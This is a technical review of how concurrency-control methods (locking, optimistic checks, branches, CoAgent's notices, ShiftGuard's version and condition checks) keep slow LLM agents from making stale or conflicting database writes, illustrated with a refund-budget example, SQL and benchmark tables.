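| YCSB, many conflicts | 2.2 times Wound-Wait, 3.1 times MOCC, the others near zero |
| TPC-C, one warehouse | 2.2 times Wound-Wait, over 10 times the others |
| Flight booking | 2 times Wound-Wait, 2.5 times Silo |

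The paper's headline improvement of up to four orders of magnitude overstates ATCC's advantage, because some of the rivals complete almost no agent transactions when conflicts are common. Wound-Wait is a fairer comparison, and ATCC beats it by a factor of about two, which is still a useful gain. Ordinary programs benefit as well. In the flight test, ATCC completed about 5,000 transactions per second in total, roughly as many as Silo and almost ten times as many as Wound-Wait. Only one in 10,000 transactions took longer than about 70 seconds with ATCC, compared with about 290 seconds with Wound-Wait.

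Silo's late checks kept the ordinary programs fast, but those programs' short transactions kept changing rows that the agents had read, so the agents repeatedly had to start over. An administrator who monitored only total throughput would see thousands of successful transactions per second and might not notice the restarts.

The token counts in the YCSB tests are estimates. Zhou and colleagues multiplied the number of operations by 2,703 tokens, a figure from the flight agent, and by one plus the abort rate. Ten operations without an abort therefore always count as 27,030 tokens. When conflicts were common, the estimates were about 35,000 tokens per transaction for ATCC and over 500,000 for Silo and Polaris. These figures imply about 0.3 aborts per completed transaction for ATCC and more than 17 for the other two. The difference in tokens reflects ATCC's lower abort rate and is not an additional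 saving.

### What the tests leave out

The biggest omission is long thinking times. In the benchmarks, clients paused for only 1 to 20 ms between operations, so a transaction of ten operations lasted about a tenth of a second if it met no conflict. The flight agent's transactions took about 200 times as long. Most of the results in the table above are therefore for fast programs that pause briefly, not for a model that thinks for 45 seconds while holding a lock on a busy row. By the earlier running-total calculation, no scheduling can get 20 updates per second through a row that someone holds that long. ATCC can only delay the lock, or take it away from the agent and waste the thinking.

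The flight test is more realistic, but it covers only two of the six rivals because the others don't accept ordinary SQL. ATCC reached about 2.5 agent transactions per second. About 38 of the 48 clients were agents, so each agent completed one transaction about every 15 seconds, which is close to the time the model needs anyway. That suggests locks were no longer the main limit, at least when travellers mostly want different seats.

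Booking a flight also fits the three phases unusually well. The refund task doesn't, because the agent writes in its first step and thinks again before each later one. ATCC would probably treat the transaction as being in its commit phase from the beginning, and so hold locks through most of the thinking. Agents that try a change, look at the result and then try another would have the same problem.

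Zhou and colleagues also didn't test ATCC without its trained policy, so it isn't clear whether a simple rule, such as locking the busy rows at the first write, would do nearly as well. None of the tests included savepoints, a pre-commit check or a person reviewing the result. A company can't add ATCC to an existing PostgreSQL server, because ATCC changes how the storage engine takes locks and commits transactions.

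### Salesforce's ban on outside calls

The business software platform Salesforce avoids part of the problem in Apex, its programming language. According to Salesforce's *Transaction Control*, an Apex program that has changed data without committing can't make a callout, which is a request to an outside service. If it tries, it gets the error "You have uncommitted work pending. Please commit or rollback before calling out."

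A call to a model on another company's servers is a callout too, so an Apex version of the refund task could not insert the refund rows and then ask the model for the next statement in the same transaction. It would have to get all the SQL from the model before making any changes, or commit after each step and lose the ability to roll back the whole task.

Savepoints don't get around the rule. A program has to release its savepoints before a callout, and releasing one doesn't commit the changes made since, so the callout still fails. But if a step fails, the program can roll back to the savepoint, release it and then call the model for a correction. Before version 60.0 of the platform's interface, this failed too, because a program couldn't make a callout once it had created a savepoint.

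The rule blocks a 50 ms model call as well as a 45-second one, and it rules out asking a second model to judge an uncommitted result. But it guarantees that no customer waits for a row write-locked by a program that is waiting for a model, without anyone having to choose a sensible timeout. A runtime for another database could copy the rule by finishing the model call before opening the transaction, though the data may then change between the call and the write.

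### Branches instead of open transactions

A branch is a separate writable copy of a database that shares its unchanged data with the original. An agent can work on a branch for an hour, in as many short transactions as it likes, without locking anything that other users need. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Neon, which offers PostgreSQL databases with branches, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. *CHRONOS* (Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer of the same name that adds branches to existing databases, file systems and search indexes. It creates a branch by changing only a few records about who can see what, and copies a row when a branch first changes it. Using it reduces PostgreSQL's throughput by a factor of 1.18 to 1.75. In one test, 32 agents each investigated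 an incident and added a report to shared data. They finished in 378 seconds with Chronos, and in 6,876 seconds with a global lock that let one agent work at a time.

Merging the branch into the main data is the difficult step. Chronos compares each row in the branch and in the main data with its state when the branch began. If only one side has changed the row, Chronos keeps that change. If both have changed it differently, for example because a customer disputed a payment that the agent was refunding, a person, an agent or a rule written in advance has to decide. Comparing row by row also misses conflicts that involve several rows. If two agents each refund $480 on their own branches under a shared limit of $500, the branches would merge without any conflict, so the merge has to check the total again. Chronos can't yet rely on the database to enforce constraints across its branches, and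 it protects only data that every program accesses through its layer. For a refund of 12 payments, a short transaction is simpler. Branches make more sense when an agent has to try several large changes and discard most of them.

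## CoAgent: two agents changing the same data

Suppose again that the $500 limit applies to all refunds in a day, and that the company has made none today. Agent A has to refund the 12 duplicate charges, which total $480. Agent B, working for the support desk, has to refund $60 to a customer who cancelled early. Either task alone is within the limit, but together they come to $540.

Each runtime opens a transaction, and each agent starts by adding up the day's refunds:

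```sql
SELECT coalesce(sum(amount), 0)
FROM   refunds
WHERE  refunded_on = CURRENT_DATE;        -- 0
```

The two transactions then overlap:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads a total of $0 | |
| 2 | | reads a total of $0 |
| 3 | inserts refunds of $480 | |
| 4 | | inserts a refund of $60 |
| 5 | runtime checks the total: $480 | |
| 6 | | runtime checks the total: $60 |
| 7 | `COMMIT` | |
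| 8 | | `COMMIT` |

The result depends on the isolation level:

| Isolation level | A's commit | B's commit | Refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read committed | succeeds | succeeds | $540 |
| Repeatable read (snapshot) | succeeds | succeeds | $540 |
| Serializable | succeeds | fails with error 40001 | $480 |

Under serializable isolation, B's runtime receives the error "could not serialize access due to read/write dependencies among transactions", and A's runtime receives none. According to the PostgreSQL wiki's *SSI*, PostgreSQL waits until one transaction has committed before it cancels the other, so that at least one makes progress. B's transaction then fails at its next statement, or at COMMIT if it has no more statements. On the retry, B reads a total of $480, and its $60 no longer fits. If B had committed first, A would have received the error, and 12 customers would still be waiting for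 their money.

PostgreSQL's manual warns programs not to rely on anything they read in a transaction that later aborted. B's context still contains the total of $0, so the runtime's message about the retry should say that this figure is no longer valid.

Repeatable read can even do worse than read committed here. If B's runtime ran its check after A committed, read committed would give the check a new snapshot, so the check would find $540 and the runtime would roll back. Under repeatable read, the check would still use the snapshot from step 2 and find only B's own $60.

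This anomaly is called write skew. Two transactions each read data that the other is changing, but they write to different rows, so neither overwrites the other's changes. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defined it and gave an example much like the refund budget. A set of jobs may take at most eight hours in total and already takes seven. Two transactions each add a one-hour job, and snapshot isolation accepts both because each inserts its own row, which brings the total to nine hours.

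Serializable isolation prevents write skew only between transactions that use it. If the support desk's program ran at PostgreSQL's default level, it and a serializable agent could together overspend the budget. Many companies don't use serializable isolation. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) reports that few customers of Aurora, an Amazon database, choose it in production. The paper describes a related Amazon database that offers only snapshot isolation.

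One workaround is to make both transactions write to the same row. If every refund also had to update a single budget row for the day, B would wait at that update until A committed. Under repeatable read, B would then get a different error, "could not serialize access due to concurrent update". But every refund would have to queue for that one row, and the same kind of queuing is how a slow agent could stall the billing program in the running-total example.

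### Locking until commit, or checking at the end

ATCC switches between pessimistic and optimistic control, both of which can give serializable results. The classical pessimistic method is two-phase locking. A transaction takes a shared lock before each read and an exclusive lock before each write, and holds these locks until it commits. Several transactions can hold shared locks on the same data, but an exclusive lock excludes all other locks on that data.

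With locking, A and B would both take a shared lock on the day's refunds. Each would then need an exclusive lock to insert its own refund, so each would wait for the other. The database would have to break the deadlock by aborting one of them. With optimistic control, which checks for conflicts at the end, A would commit and B would start again.

PostgreSQL's serializable level is closer to the optimistic method but aborts less readily. If A changes something that B has read, PostgreSQL can still let both commit, as though B had run first. In the refund case, it has to abort one of them because neither read the other's refund, which couldn't happen if one had run after the other.

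Both methods work less well when a model takes a long time between statements, a problem ATCC tries to reduce. Berenson and colleagues warned in 1995 that short transactions would probably force long updates to abort under snapshot isolation. Agents add to the conflicts by reading much more than they change. They may search a whole code repository or list every program on a cluster before choosing what to edit. When a query scans a whole table, PostgreSQL treats the entire table as read, which makes conflicts more likely. For example, if a refunds table has no index on the date, an agent that looks up only yesterday's refunds can conflict with one that is making today's.

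Optimistic control needs somewhere to keep unfinished writes, and locking needs a way to undo writes after a deadlock. Unlike a database, a live cluster of servers has neither, because a change takes effect as soon as the agent makes it.

### How CoAgent works

*CoAgent* (June 2026), by Hongtao Lyu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes a runtime of the same name for such systems. When one agent changes something that another has read, the runtime notifies the second agent, whose model decides what to repair. Agents don't have to wait for locks or start over.

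1. At launch, the runtime ranks the agents. The final result has to match what they would have produced by running one after another in that order.
2. Each tool call declares which objects it reads and writes. An object might be a file, a database row or a program on a cluster.
3. When an agent reads an object, the runtime returns the value as its own writes and those of earlier-ranked agents have left it. Changes by later-ranked agents stay hidden.
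4. Writes take effect immediately. If a later-ranked agent has already changed the object, the runtime undoes that change, applies the earlier-ranked one and then reapplies the other. It skips this if the later-ranked agent simply overwrote the object, since the final value would be the same.
5. If the write affects something a later-ranked agent has read, the runtime adds a notice with the new value to that agent's context. The model can keep its plan, repair the affected steps or withdraw them.

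Notices go only to later-ranked agents. Lyu and colleagues explain why with an example in which one agent sets *x* to half of *y* and another sets *y* to half of *x*. If each agent were notified of the other's changes, both would recalculate forever. With ranks, the earlier agent calculates once, the later one uses the result, and both stop.

To support the undo in step 4, every tool that writes has three parts. *Prepare* saves whatever the undo will need before *exec* makes the change, and *reverse* restores the earlier state. For a tool that drops a database, *prepare* would save a copy of the schema and all the rows. This avoids the main weakness of GoEx's undo statements, which could not recover values that nobody had saved. But copying a large database before every risky command could take longer than the task.

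Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, have no inverse. CoAgent does not run them until every earlier-ranked agent has committed.

A separate agent called the ToolSmith writes the tools. It can read the target system but not change it. Lyu and colleagues tested it on 71 tasks in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster of servers. Starting with no tools, the ToolSmith built 25, of which 12 could write, and all 12 had a working inverse. An agent using these tools solved 63 of the tasks, while one with an ordinary command line solved 45. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the tool list, which gave the agent ideas about what to check, so the result is weak evidence about the value of undo.

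### A canary built on a bad image

One of CoAgent's test cases shows how the conflict arises. In Kubernetes, a deployment describes a program and names the software image it runs. A faulty update has left three deployments, including one called `geo`, on the wrong image. Agent A has to find and repair them all. Agent B has to prepare a canary, a copy of `geo` that will later receive a small share of the traffic.

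Without coordination, A lists the deployments and finds the three bad ones. B then reads `geo`'s image, which is still wrong, and creates the canary from it. After that, A repairs its three deployments. Both agents report success, but the canary still has the bad image. A sees the canary in its closing check but decides it is outside the task.

Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have avoided this. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had gone first, A would have found four bad deployments. As with the refund budget, each agent read something that the other later changed, but they wrote to different objects, so the common precaution of assigning each agent its own objects to change would not have helped. No one would have noticed the problem soon, because the canary had no running copies until the next release.

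Lyu and colleagues ran the same case with each method:

| Method | Time | Canary's final image |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | good |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | bad |
| Locking until commit | 53.1 s | good |
| Check at the end, with restart | 63.7 s | good |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | good |

With locking, the agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The runtime undid B's work, and B had to wait for A to commit before redoing it. With a check at the end, B failed the check because its opening survey of the cluster had included the deployments that A repaired, and B lost about 32 seconds of work.

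With CoAgent, B received a notice when A repaired `geo`. B read the image again and corrected the canary with one command, 6.4 seconds after A's write. The rest of B's work was still valid. The run used 1.2 times as many tokens as running the agents one after the other.

### Results from ten conflicting pairs

Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from WorkBench, a simulated office with email, calendars and customer records, and five from AIOpsLab, in which agents repair a live Kubernetes cluster. The original tasks don't interfere with one another, so the team wrote a conflicting task for each. They ran each pair ten times with each method, using DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model. They counted a trial as correct if its result matched that of running the two agents one after the other, in either order.

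| Method | Speed | Tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 1× | 1× | baseline for correctness |
| No coordination | about 1.5× | about 1× | 13% of trials correct |
| Locking until commit | 1.04× | substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Check at the end, with restart | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 aborts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | correctness within 5% of the baseline |

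Two agents can't quite double the speed, because each pair of tasks takes as long as the slower one. CoAgent therefore gets most of the possible speedup. Locking gets almost none, because both agents start by reading widely under shared locks and then block each other's writes.

In five of CoAgent's 100 trials, the model received a notice and wrongly treated it as irrelevant. CoAgent's proof of serializability assumes that models judge notices correctly and that agents change shared data only through registered tools. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, and ordinary tasks conflict less often than the ones in these trials. But 5% is a high failure rate for a spending limit, and serializable transactions would enforce the limit every time if all writers used them. The runtime could catch some errors by adding up the refunds again at the end.

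The tests did not include a live SQL database, which would pose extra problems for CoAgent. An earlier-ranked agent may query the database after a later-ranked one has written to it. CoAgent can't keep a copy of the whole database for every such query, so it undoes the later-ranked writes, runs the query and leaves the affected agents to decide whether to write again. Any program that reads the database directly would see rows change back and forth.

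Such programs would also see every write immediately. In the refund example, the payout program could send B's $60 before B received the notice about A's $480. To prevent this, the company would have to register refunds as irreversible, and B would have to wait for A to commit. A database transaction is better here, because the payout program can't read an uncommitted refund. CoAgent is more useful for systems that have no transactions.

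### Restarts are cheaper for shorter steps

Sajjad Khan's *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* is more favorable to the classical methods. Khan ran 900 sessions with GPT-4o, divided among three workloads and three runtimes, and counted the sessions in which an agent worked from a value that another agent then changed.

| Runtime | Editor and reviewer | Planner and executor | Three agents handling a ticket |
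|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locking | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snapshot, with a check at commit | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The 100% results from the design, because both agents had to read the document before either wrote to it. The 3% came from agents that read a ticket and passed on a decision without writing anything, so the runtime never checked their reads.

The zeros make both methods look better than they are. Khan's locking runtime drops a conflicting operation instead of waiting for the lock. In the editor and reviewer workload, both methods prevented stale data from spreading by discarding the reviewer's change in every session.

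Checking at commit increased token use by about 8% on one workload and had no clear effect on the others. Locking raised the cost of the ticket workload by 62% with GPT-4o, and by 124% when Khan repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a further test with more conflicts, on GPT-4o-mini, the percentage increase in tokens from checking was about 1.08 times the abort rate, so token use would rise by about 11% if one operation in ten aborted.

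This is much less than the 83% that Lyu and colleagues measured. Their pairs were designed to conflict, and each restart repeated an agent's whole task, whereas an abort in Khan's test repeated only one generation. Dividing a task into shorter transactions should therefore keep the amount of repeated work acceptable, provided that each part makes sense on its own.

Khan also measured how often an outdated value affects the outcome, by giving the model the old value and then the new one. The decision changed in all 43 cases for the reviewer, 18 of 33 for an engineer and none of 100 for an editor. This supports CoAgent's assumption that many conflicts need no repair. It also suggests that a runtime can't determine which conflicts need repair from the reads and writes alone.

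How often such conflicts occur depends on how agents share data. Khan found none in 600 public traces from six agent frameworks, few of which had agents reading and writing shared data. In a test where three agents read and updated a shared workspace, conflicts occurred in 90 of 100 sessions.

### What agents should be able to rely on

*Position*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that developers of multi-agent systems should put concurrency control first. Xin Yang, Letian Li and colleagues think many failures blamed on poor communication are really stale reads or lost updates. They cite a coding test in which agents with separate copies of a repository succeeded 63.3% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a single agent and 55.5% for agents sharing one copy.

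The CoAgent paper argues that better models won't solve the problem, because conflicts become more likely as the number of agents grows. This is convincing for detecting conflicts, since even an excellent model can't respond to a change it can't see. It is less convincing for repairing them, which CoAgent mostly leaves to the model. The paper's comparison of methods uses arrows for better and worse instead of measurements, so it doesn't help a developer decide how much isolation to use.

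In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026) doubt that full serializability suits long tasks with nested subtasks. They want the runtime to record everything each agent reads and writes, and to let agents repair conflicts where possible. In their example of write skew, one agent finds no uses of a definition and deletes it, while another sees the definition and adds a use. The agents edit different files, so the changes merge cleanly, but the program breaks.

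They tested the idea on a change to the web framework Django, using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Running the agents in parallel according to a plan took about 40% less time but introduced errors. They then gave the failed plan back to the planning model, which identified the missing dependencies. The new plan worked and was 1.23 times as fast as running the agents in turn, not counting the failed run that revealed the dependencies.

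Even serializable transactions protect only the reads that the database tracks. PostgreSQL doesn't track a total that the agent read before BEGIN or a spending policy in a separate document. If a manager cuts the budget to $400 while agent A is generating its write, PostgreSQL will still commit the $480.

He and Yu propose two possible guarantees for such cases. The strict one requires everything the agent relied on to be unchanged at the commit. The weaker one allows changes but requires the proposed write to be tested against the current values, which the runtime must keep fixed until the commit is durable. The weaker guarantee is enough for the refund budget, because whether $480 fits depends on today's limit and total at the moment of the write, not on what the agent read earlier.

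## ShiftGuard: a short transaction with a check at the write

A runtime can avoid most of the problems of long transactions by opening one only after the agent has returned a proposal. The agent reads the data under autocommit, so no other program waits for a lock while the model generates text. The runtime then opens a transaction, checks the proposal against the current data, writes it and commits, all within a few milliseconds.

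The drawback is that the data can change between the agent's read and the runtime's write, so the runtime has to detect any change that would make the proposal wrong. ShiftGuard is a test system that measures how well different checks detect such changes. Zheng, Long and colleagues first described it in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (September 2026).

### Checking a version or a condition

Suppose the agent has read the 12 duplicate payments and proposes to refund them. Each row of `payments` has a `version` column, which a trigger raises by one at every update. When the agent reads the rows, the runtime saves their ids and versions in a table called `read_71`. A version check lets the write through only if nobody has changed those rows since:

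```sql
UPDATE payments p
SET    status = 'refunded', refund_task = 71
FROM   read_71 r
WHERE  p.id = r.id
  AND  p.version = r.version;             -- UPDATE 12
```

A condition check ignores the version and tests the facts that make the refund correct:

```sql
UPDATE payments p
SET    status = 'refunded', refund_task = 71
FROM   read_71 r
WHERE  p.id = r.id
  AND  p.status = 'paid'
  AND  p.amount = 40.00;                  -- UPDATE 12
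```

In both cases the runtime commits if the count is 12 and rolls back if it is lower.

The test has to be part of the UPDATE. If another program is changing one of the rows, the UPDATE waits for that program to commit, and PostgreSQL then evaluates the WHERE clause again on the new version of the row. If a runtime instead read the status with a SELECT, compared it in its own code and sent an unconditional UPDATE, another program could change the row between the two statements.

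The two checks respond differently to the same events:

| While the agent thinks | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|
| a customer disputes one of the payments | blocks | blocks |
| the support desk adds a note to one of the payments | blocks | allows |
| the support desk repays a customer and records it in another table | allows | allows |

Blocking a refund because of a note is wasteful, and it happens often with slow agents. In the earlier ATCC example, the 12 rows had a 41% chance of all staying unchanged for 45 seconds. If only one change in ten matters to the refund, a condition check would pass about 91% of the time.

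Neither check tests whether the agent chose the right payments. If it picked 12 retries from 3 April by mistake, both would pass. The runtime can still run the sum and the twin query before committing, since they take only milliseconds.

With a short transaction, the agent can't look at its uncommitted changes before deciding on the next step, so it has to propose all three steps of the longer refund task together. A person can't take time to inspect the uncommitted result either. The runtime can partly make up for this with a rehearsal. It runs the statements, saves the row counts and the changed rows, rolls back immediately and shows the reviewer what it saved. Once the reviewer approves, it runs the statements again with the check in place.

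### Harmful and harmless changes in pairs

ShiftGuard covers sixteen operations on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting someone a role. The model returns the name of an operation, the object to apply it to, the version it read and how confident it is, but doesn't write SQL. Zheng and colleagues declared the conditions under which each operation is allowed, and the runtime puts them into the UPDATE. Every operation requires that policy allows it, the data is intact and nobody has already done it, and each also has a condition of its own.

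They then paired changes that break a condition with changes that don't. In one case, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and proposes promoting it for general use. In the harmful variant, the validation fails before the write. In the harmless one, an audit counter on the same row goes up. Both changes raise the row's version from 17 to 18. Some harmless changes affect only a note in another table and leave the row's version unchanged.

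To compare the checks fairly, the team collected 3,456 proposals from three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B), froze them, and replayed each one under every check. A later revision of the paper added tests on PostgreSQL 18.1. The main one used scripted proposals, which always named the correct operation, and forced the change into the gap before the write. Each method faced 3,520 decisions:

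| Method | Unsafe writes, of all decisions | Harmless changes blocked | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write with no check | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Check first, then a separate write | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Block if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| Version check | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Condition check | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| `SERIALIZABLE` transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |
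| `FOR UPDATE` transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |

These percentages largely reflect the design of the test. Harmful changes made up 1,600 of the 3,520 decisions (45.5%), and a write with no check went wrong in all of them. Of the 1,600 harmless changes, 1,280 were to the row itself, and the version check blocked all of those. The table is good evidence of which kinds of change each method lets through, but not of how often a company would encounter them.

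A second test is closer to normal use. Other programs changed rows at random times while the agents paused for up to 0.3 seconds. With 16 of these programs, the longest pause and mostly harmful changes, 66% of unchecked writes were unsafe. As the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%, the share of attempts that the version check needlessly blocked rose from 4.8% to 45.5%. At 70%, the condition check safely completed 77.8% of attempts, compared with 33.5% for the version check.

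The separate check allowed far fewer unsafe writes here than in the forced test, at most 0.2%, because the gap between the check and the write lasted less than a millisecond. That rate is low enough for the bug to go unnoticed in ordinary testing and later cause an occasional wrong refund.

### Conditions that nobody declared

A condition check catches only the problems its conditions cover. When Zheng and colleagues removed the policy condition, the check missed every change of policy. Removing the operation's own condition let outdated proposals through for 13 of the 16 operations. Removing only the integrity condition did no damage, because the test for work already done happened to catch the same cases. Removing both the integrity condition and that test let some half-finished operations through, so a condition that seems redundant may still be needed when another is missing.

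They also tried five hazards that the declared conditions didn't mention:

| What changed before the write | Condition check | Version check |
|---|---|---|
| The approval for a role expired | allows | blocks |
| Someone promoted a newer snapshot | allows | blocks |
| Another replacement of the same credential began | allows | blocks |
| A new job began to use the file about to be deleted | allows | allows |
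| The quota for extra workers ran out | allows | allows |

The condition check missed all five changes in every trial. The version check caught the first three because they touched the same row, although nobody had anticipated them. The best argument for version checks is that they catch every change to the row, including harmful ones that nobody knew to write a condition for.

A company could combine the two by having the trigger leave the version unchanged when an update touches only columns marked as harmless, such as the payment's note. A new column would count as important until someone marked it as harmless. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but it would probably avoid most of the needless blocks without requiring a complete list of dangerous changes.

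### Conditions in another table

Both checks missed the file and quota hazards because the change was in a different table. The refund has the same problem if the support desk records its bank transfers in a separate `bank_transfers` table. The UPDATE can include a condition that no transfer exists for the payment. This catches a transfer committed before the UPDATE starts, but it can miss one that is still in progress.

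Suppose the support desk's program has locked a payment and inserted the transfer but not yet committed. The agent's UPDATE begins, takes its snapshot and waits for the lock. When the support desk commits, the UPDATE continues, but it still checks for transfers in its old snapshot, so it misses the new one and the customer gets the money twice. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, an update under read committed can see concurrent changes to the rows it is updating but not to other rows.

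The remedy is to take the lock first and look for transfers in a new statement, which gets a new snapshot:

```sql
BEGIN ISOLATION LEVEL READ COMMITTED;

SELECT p.id
FROM   payments p
JOIN   read_71 r ON r.id = p.id
ORDER  BY p.id
FOR UPDATE OF p;                          -- waits for the support desk

UPDATE payments p
SET    status = 'refunded', refund_task = 71
FROM   read_71 r
WHERE  p.id = r.id
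  AND  p.status = 'paid'
  AND  NOT EXISTS (
         SELECT 1 FROM bank_transfers t
         WHERE  t.payment_id = p.id);     -- UPDATE 11

COMMIT;                                   -- or ROLLBACK, as here
```

The support desk's program has to follow the same order: lock the payment, confirm that nobody has refunded it, and only then record the transfer. Under repeatable read, the check could miss a refund committed while the program waited for the lock, because both statements would share the snapshot taken before the wait.

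Zheng and colleagues tested this repair on the file hazard, with 100 trials for each case. When the new job's entry was still uncommitted as the deletion began, the condition on its own allowed the unsafe deletion in all 100 trials. With the lock first, there were none. The median time for a deletion rose from 2.11 to 2.31 ms. (These times are longer than those in the previous test because they come from a different machine and include the commit.)

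A limit on the day's total refunds also needs a shared lock or serializable isolation to prevent write skew. Locking the payments isn't enough, because two agents that refund different payments lock different rows.

### The cost of SERIALIZABLE and FOR UPDATE

The database's own methods are practical in a short transaction. ShiftGuard's `SERIALIZABLE` version reads the row, checks the conditions in the runtime's code and writes. It had to retry whenever the other program changed the row, even if the change was harmless. Its median time was 0.68 ms, compared with 0.19 ms for the condition check. Both methods produced the same share of safe results.

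The retries are tolerable because they don't involve the model. A draft of the PostgreSQL manual, discussed in the developers' mailing list thread *Documenting when to retry on serialization failure*, advises programs to repeat the whole transaction, including the logic that decides which SQL to send. If an agent reasons inside the transaction, a retry means repeating that reasoning, which may take another minute. With a short transaction, the runtime only has to test the declared conditions again.

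The `FOR UPDATE` version locks the row before it checks. It never retried, because the other program waited instead, and its median time was 0.52 ms. It also had the highest share of safe results, 89.8% compared with 74.4% for the condition check, partly because the harmful change couldn't happen until the agent's write had committed. This order of events is legitimate, but it means that when a manager revokes an approval, the revocation may take effect only after the action it was meant to stop.

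Half a millisecond is negligible compared with the time a model call takes, so the difference between these methods matters mainly for rows that hundreds of transactions per second need to update.

### The version has to come from the runtime

The check in the refund example uses version numbers that the runtime saved when it served the read. A simpler design would ask the model to include the version in its proposal, much as a web browser sends back the version of a page it is editing. ShiftGuard also tested this design, which let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of the replayed decisions. The same proposals produced no unsafe writes when the check used the version saved by the runtime.

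The check can miss a harmful change when the model miscopies the row's version number. Suppose the model reads a row at version 17 but writes 18 in its proposal. If a harmful change meanwhile raises the row to version 18, the numbers match and the check passes. Phi-4-mini gave a wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions ended in an unsafe write. The Qwen and Gemma models almost always copied the number correctly, and their rate of unsafe writes never exceeded 1.1%.

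The runtime already has the version, so passing it through the model only adds a chance of error, though today's leading models would presumably copy a number more reliably than Phi-4-mini. The models' stated confidence was close to useless for predicting which writes would be unsafe, and they put 87% of their proposals in the highest tenth of the scale. This is unsurprising, since a model has no information about a change made after its last read.

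### What the agent does after a blocked write

When the runtime blocks a write, the agent has to decide whether to try again. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different messages after 1,839 blocks. In every case a harmful change had occurred, so repeating the write would have been wrong:

| Message to the agent | Agents that tried the write again |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with data from a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
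| The version changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A condition failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

An error message saying that the version has changed encourages the agent to retry with the new version, which is the normal response to such an error. Llama-3.2-3B retried in 86.7% of cases even when it had been given the current data. When the message said that a condition had failed, it retried in 13.3% of cases.

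Most of the improvement came from supplying current data and explaining that a condition had failed. Saying which condition had failed reduced retries by a further 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points the team had set in advance as a meaningful difference, but it takes no extra effort to include. For the refund, the message could be: "Payment 3107 is now `disputed`, and a refund requires `paid`. None of the 12 refunds has been made."

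*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) found a similar but smaller effect with a runtime that checks every tool call against formal rules. Five Qwen models made 983 forbidden calls when the runtime just refused them, and 719 when it also named the violated rule and added a hint. The number of actions the models corrected after a refusal rose only from 34 to 48.

The message should probably leave out the failed SQL. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six very small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, on choosing among four possible calls. The probability of choosing the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the call and its error were in the context. The models tended to copy the text of the call, and replacing that text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. Instructing the models not to repeat the call didn't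 help.

Deleting the failed attempt was the worst option Gumaan tested. It multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, because it returned the model to the context that had produced the error. This supports the earlier advice to tell an agent about a rollback instead of hiding it. Larger models may well copy less, but describing the failure takes no more tokens than the original call.

### Evidence, policy and approval outside the database

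All these checks, like serializable isolation, cover only data in the database. An agent may also rely on information from other systems, such as a supplier's certificate, a spending policy or a manager's approval.

He and Yu showed this with an agent that orders supplies. In separate tests, they replaced the supplier's certificate, changed the spending policy or revoked the manager's approval while the agent was reasoning. PostgreSQL's serializable level committed the order in every run. This was correct behavior, since no transaction in the database had conflicted with the order.

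ShiftGuard's tests included a milder case in which the runtime asked a separate service for authorization immediately before the write. Whenever the team forced a revocation into the gap between the answer and the write, the write still went ahead, which made 9.1% of all decisions unsafe. With random timing, the rate was at most 0.5%, again because the gap was short. Asking just before the write is therefore much safer than relying on what the agent read a minute earlier, but it does not rule out unsafe writes.

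Selective revalidation addresses the question of which outside changes matter. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, built a prototype called ATR that saves the conditions behind each pending action, along with the facts on which each condition depends. When a fact changes, ATR tests only the conditions that use it. Their example is a refund of £80 for a defective order, which an agent proposes when its limit is £100:

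| Change before the refund | ATR's response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | update the name and keep the refund |
| The limit falls to £90 | keep the refund |
| The record no longer shows a defect | ask the agent to plan again |
| The limit falls to £50 | block the refund |
| Someone else refunds the order | block the refund |

It is useful to distinguish planning again from blocking. If the defect record has been corrected, this refund is wrong but the customer may still need help, so the agent should plan again, whereas a second refund should be blocked.

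ATR gave the intended response in all 210,000 runs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the runs repeated 15 cases and the same rules defined both the conditions and the right answers. ATR tested an average of 0.6 conditions per change, compared with 6.0 for a version that tested everything. With 4,093 recorded reads, ATR took about 9 microseconds and the full scan took 2.6 milliseconds. Both are fast enough for an agent, so ATR's main benefit is that the model doesn't have to replan after harmless changes. A baseline that replanned after every version change did so needlessly for all 84,000 harmless changes.

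ATR can still be too late. In one test, an outside policy changed after the prototype had approved an action, and the final write checked only the version of the order's row. All 100 writes succeeded because the policy change hadn't altered that row. When the final write also checked the policy's version, the database rejected all 100.

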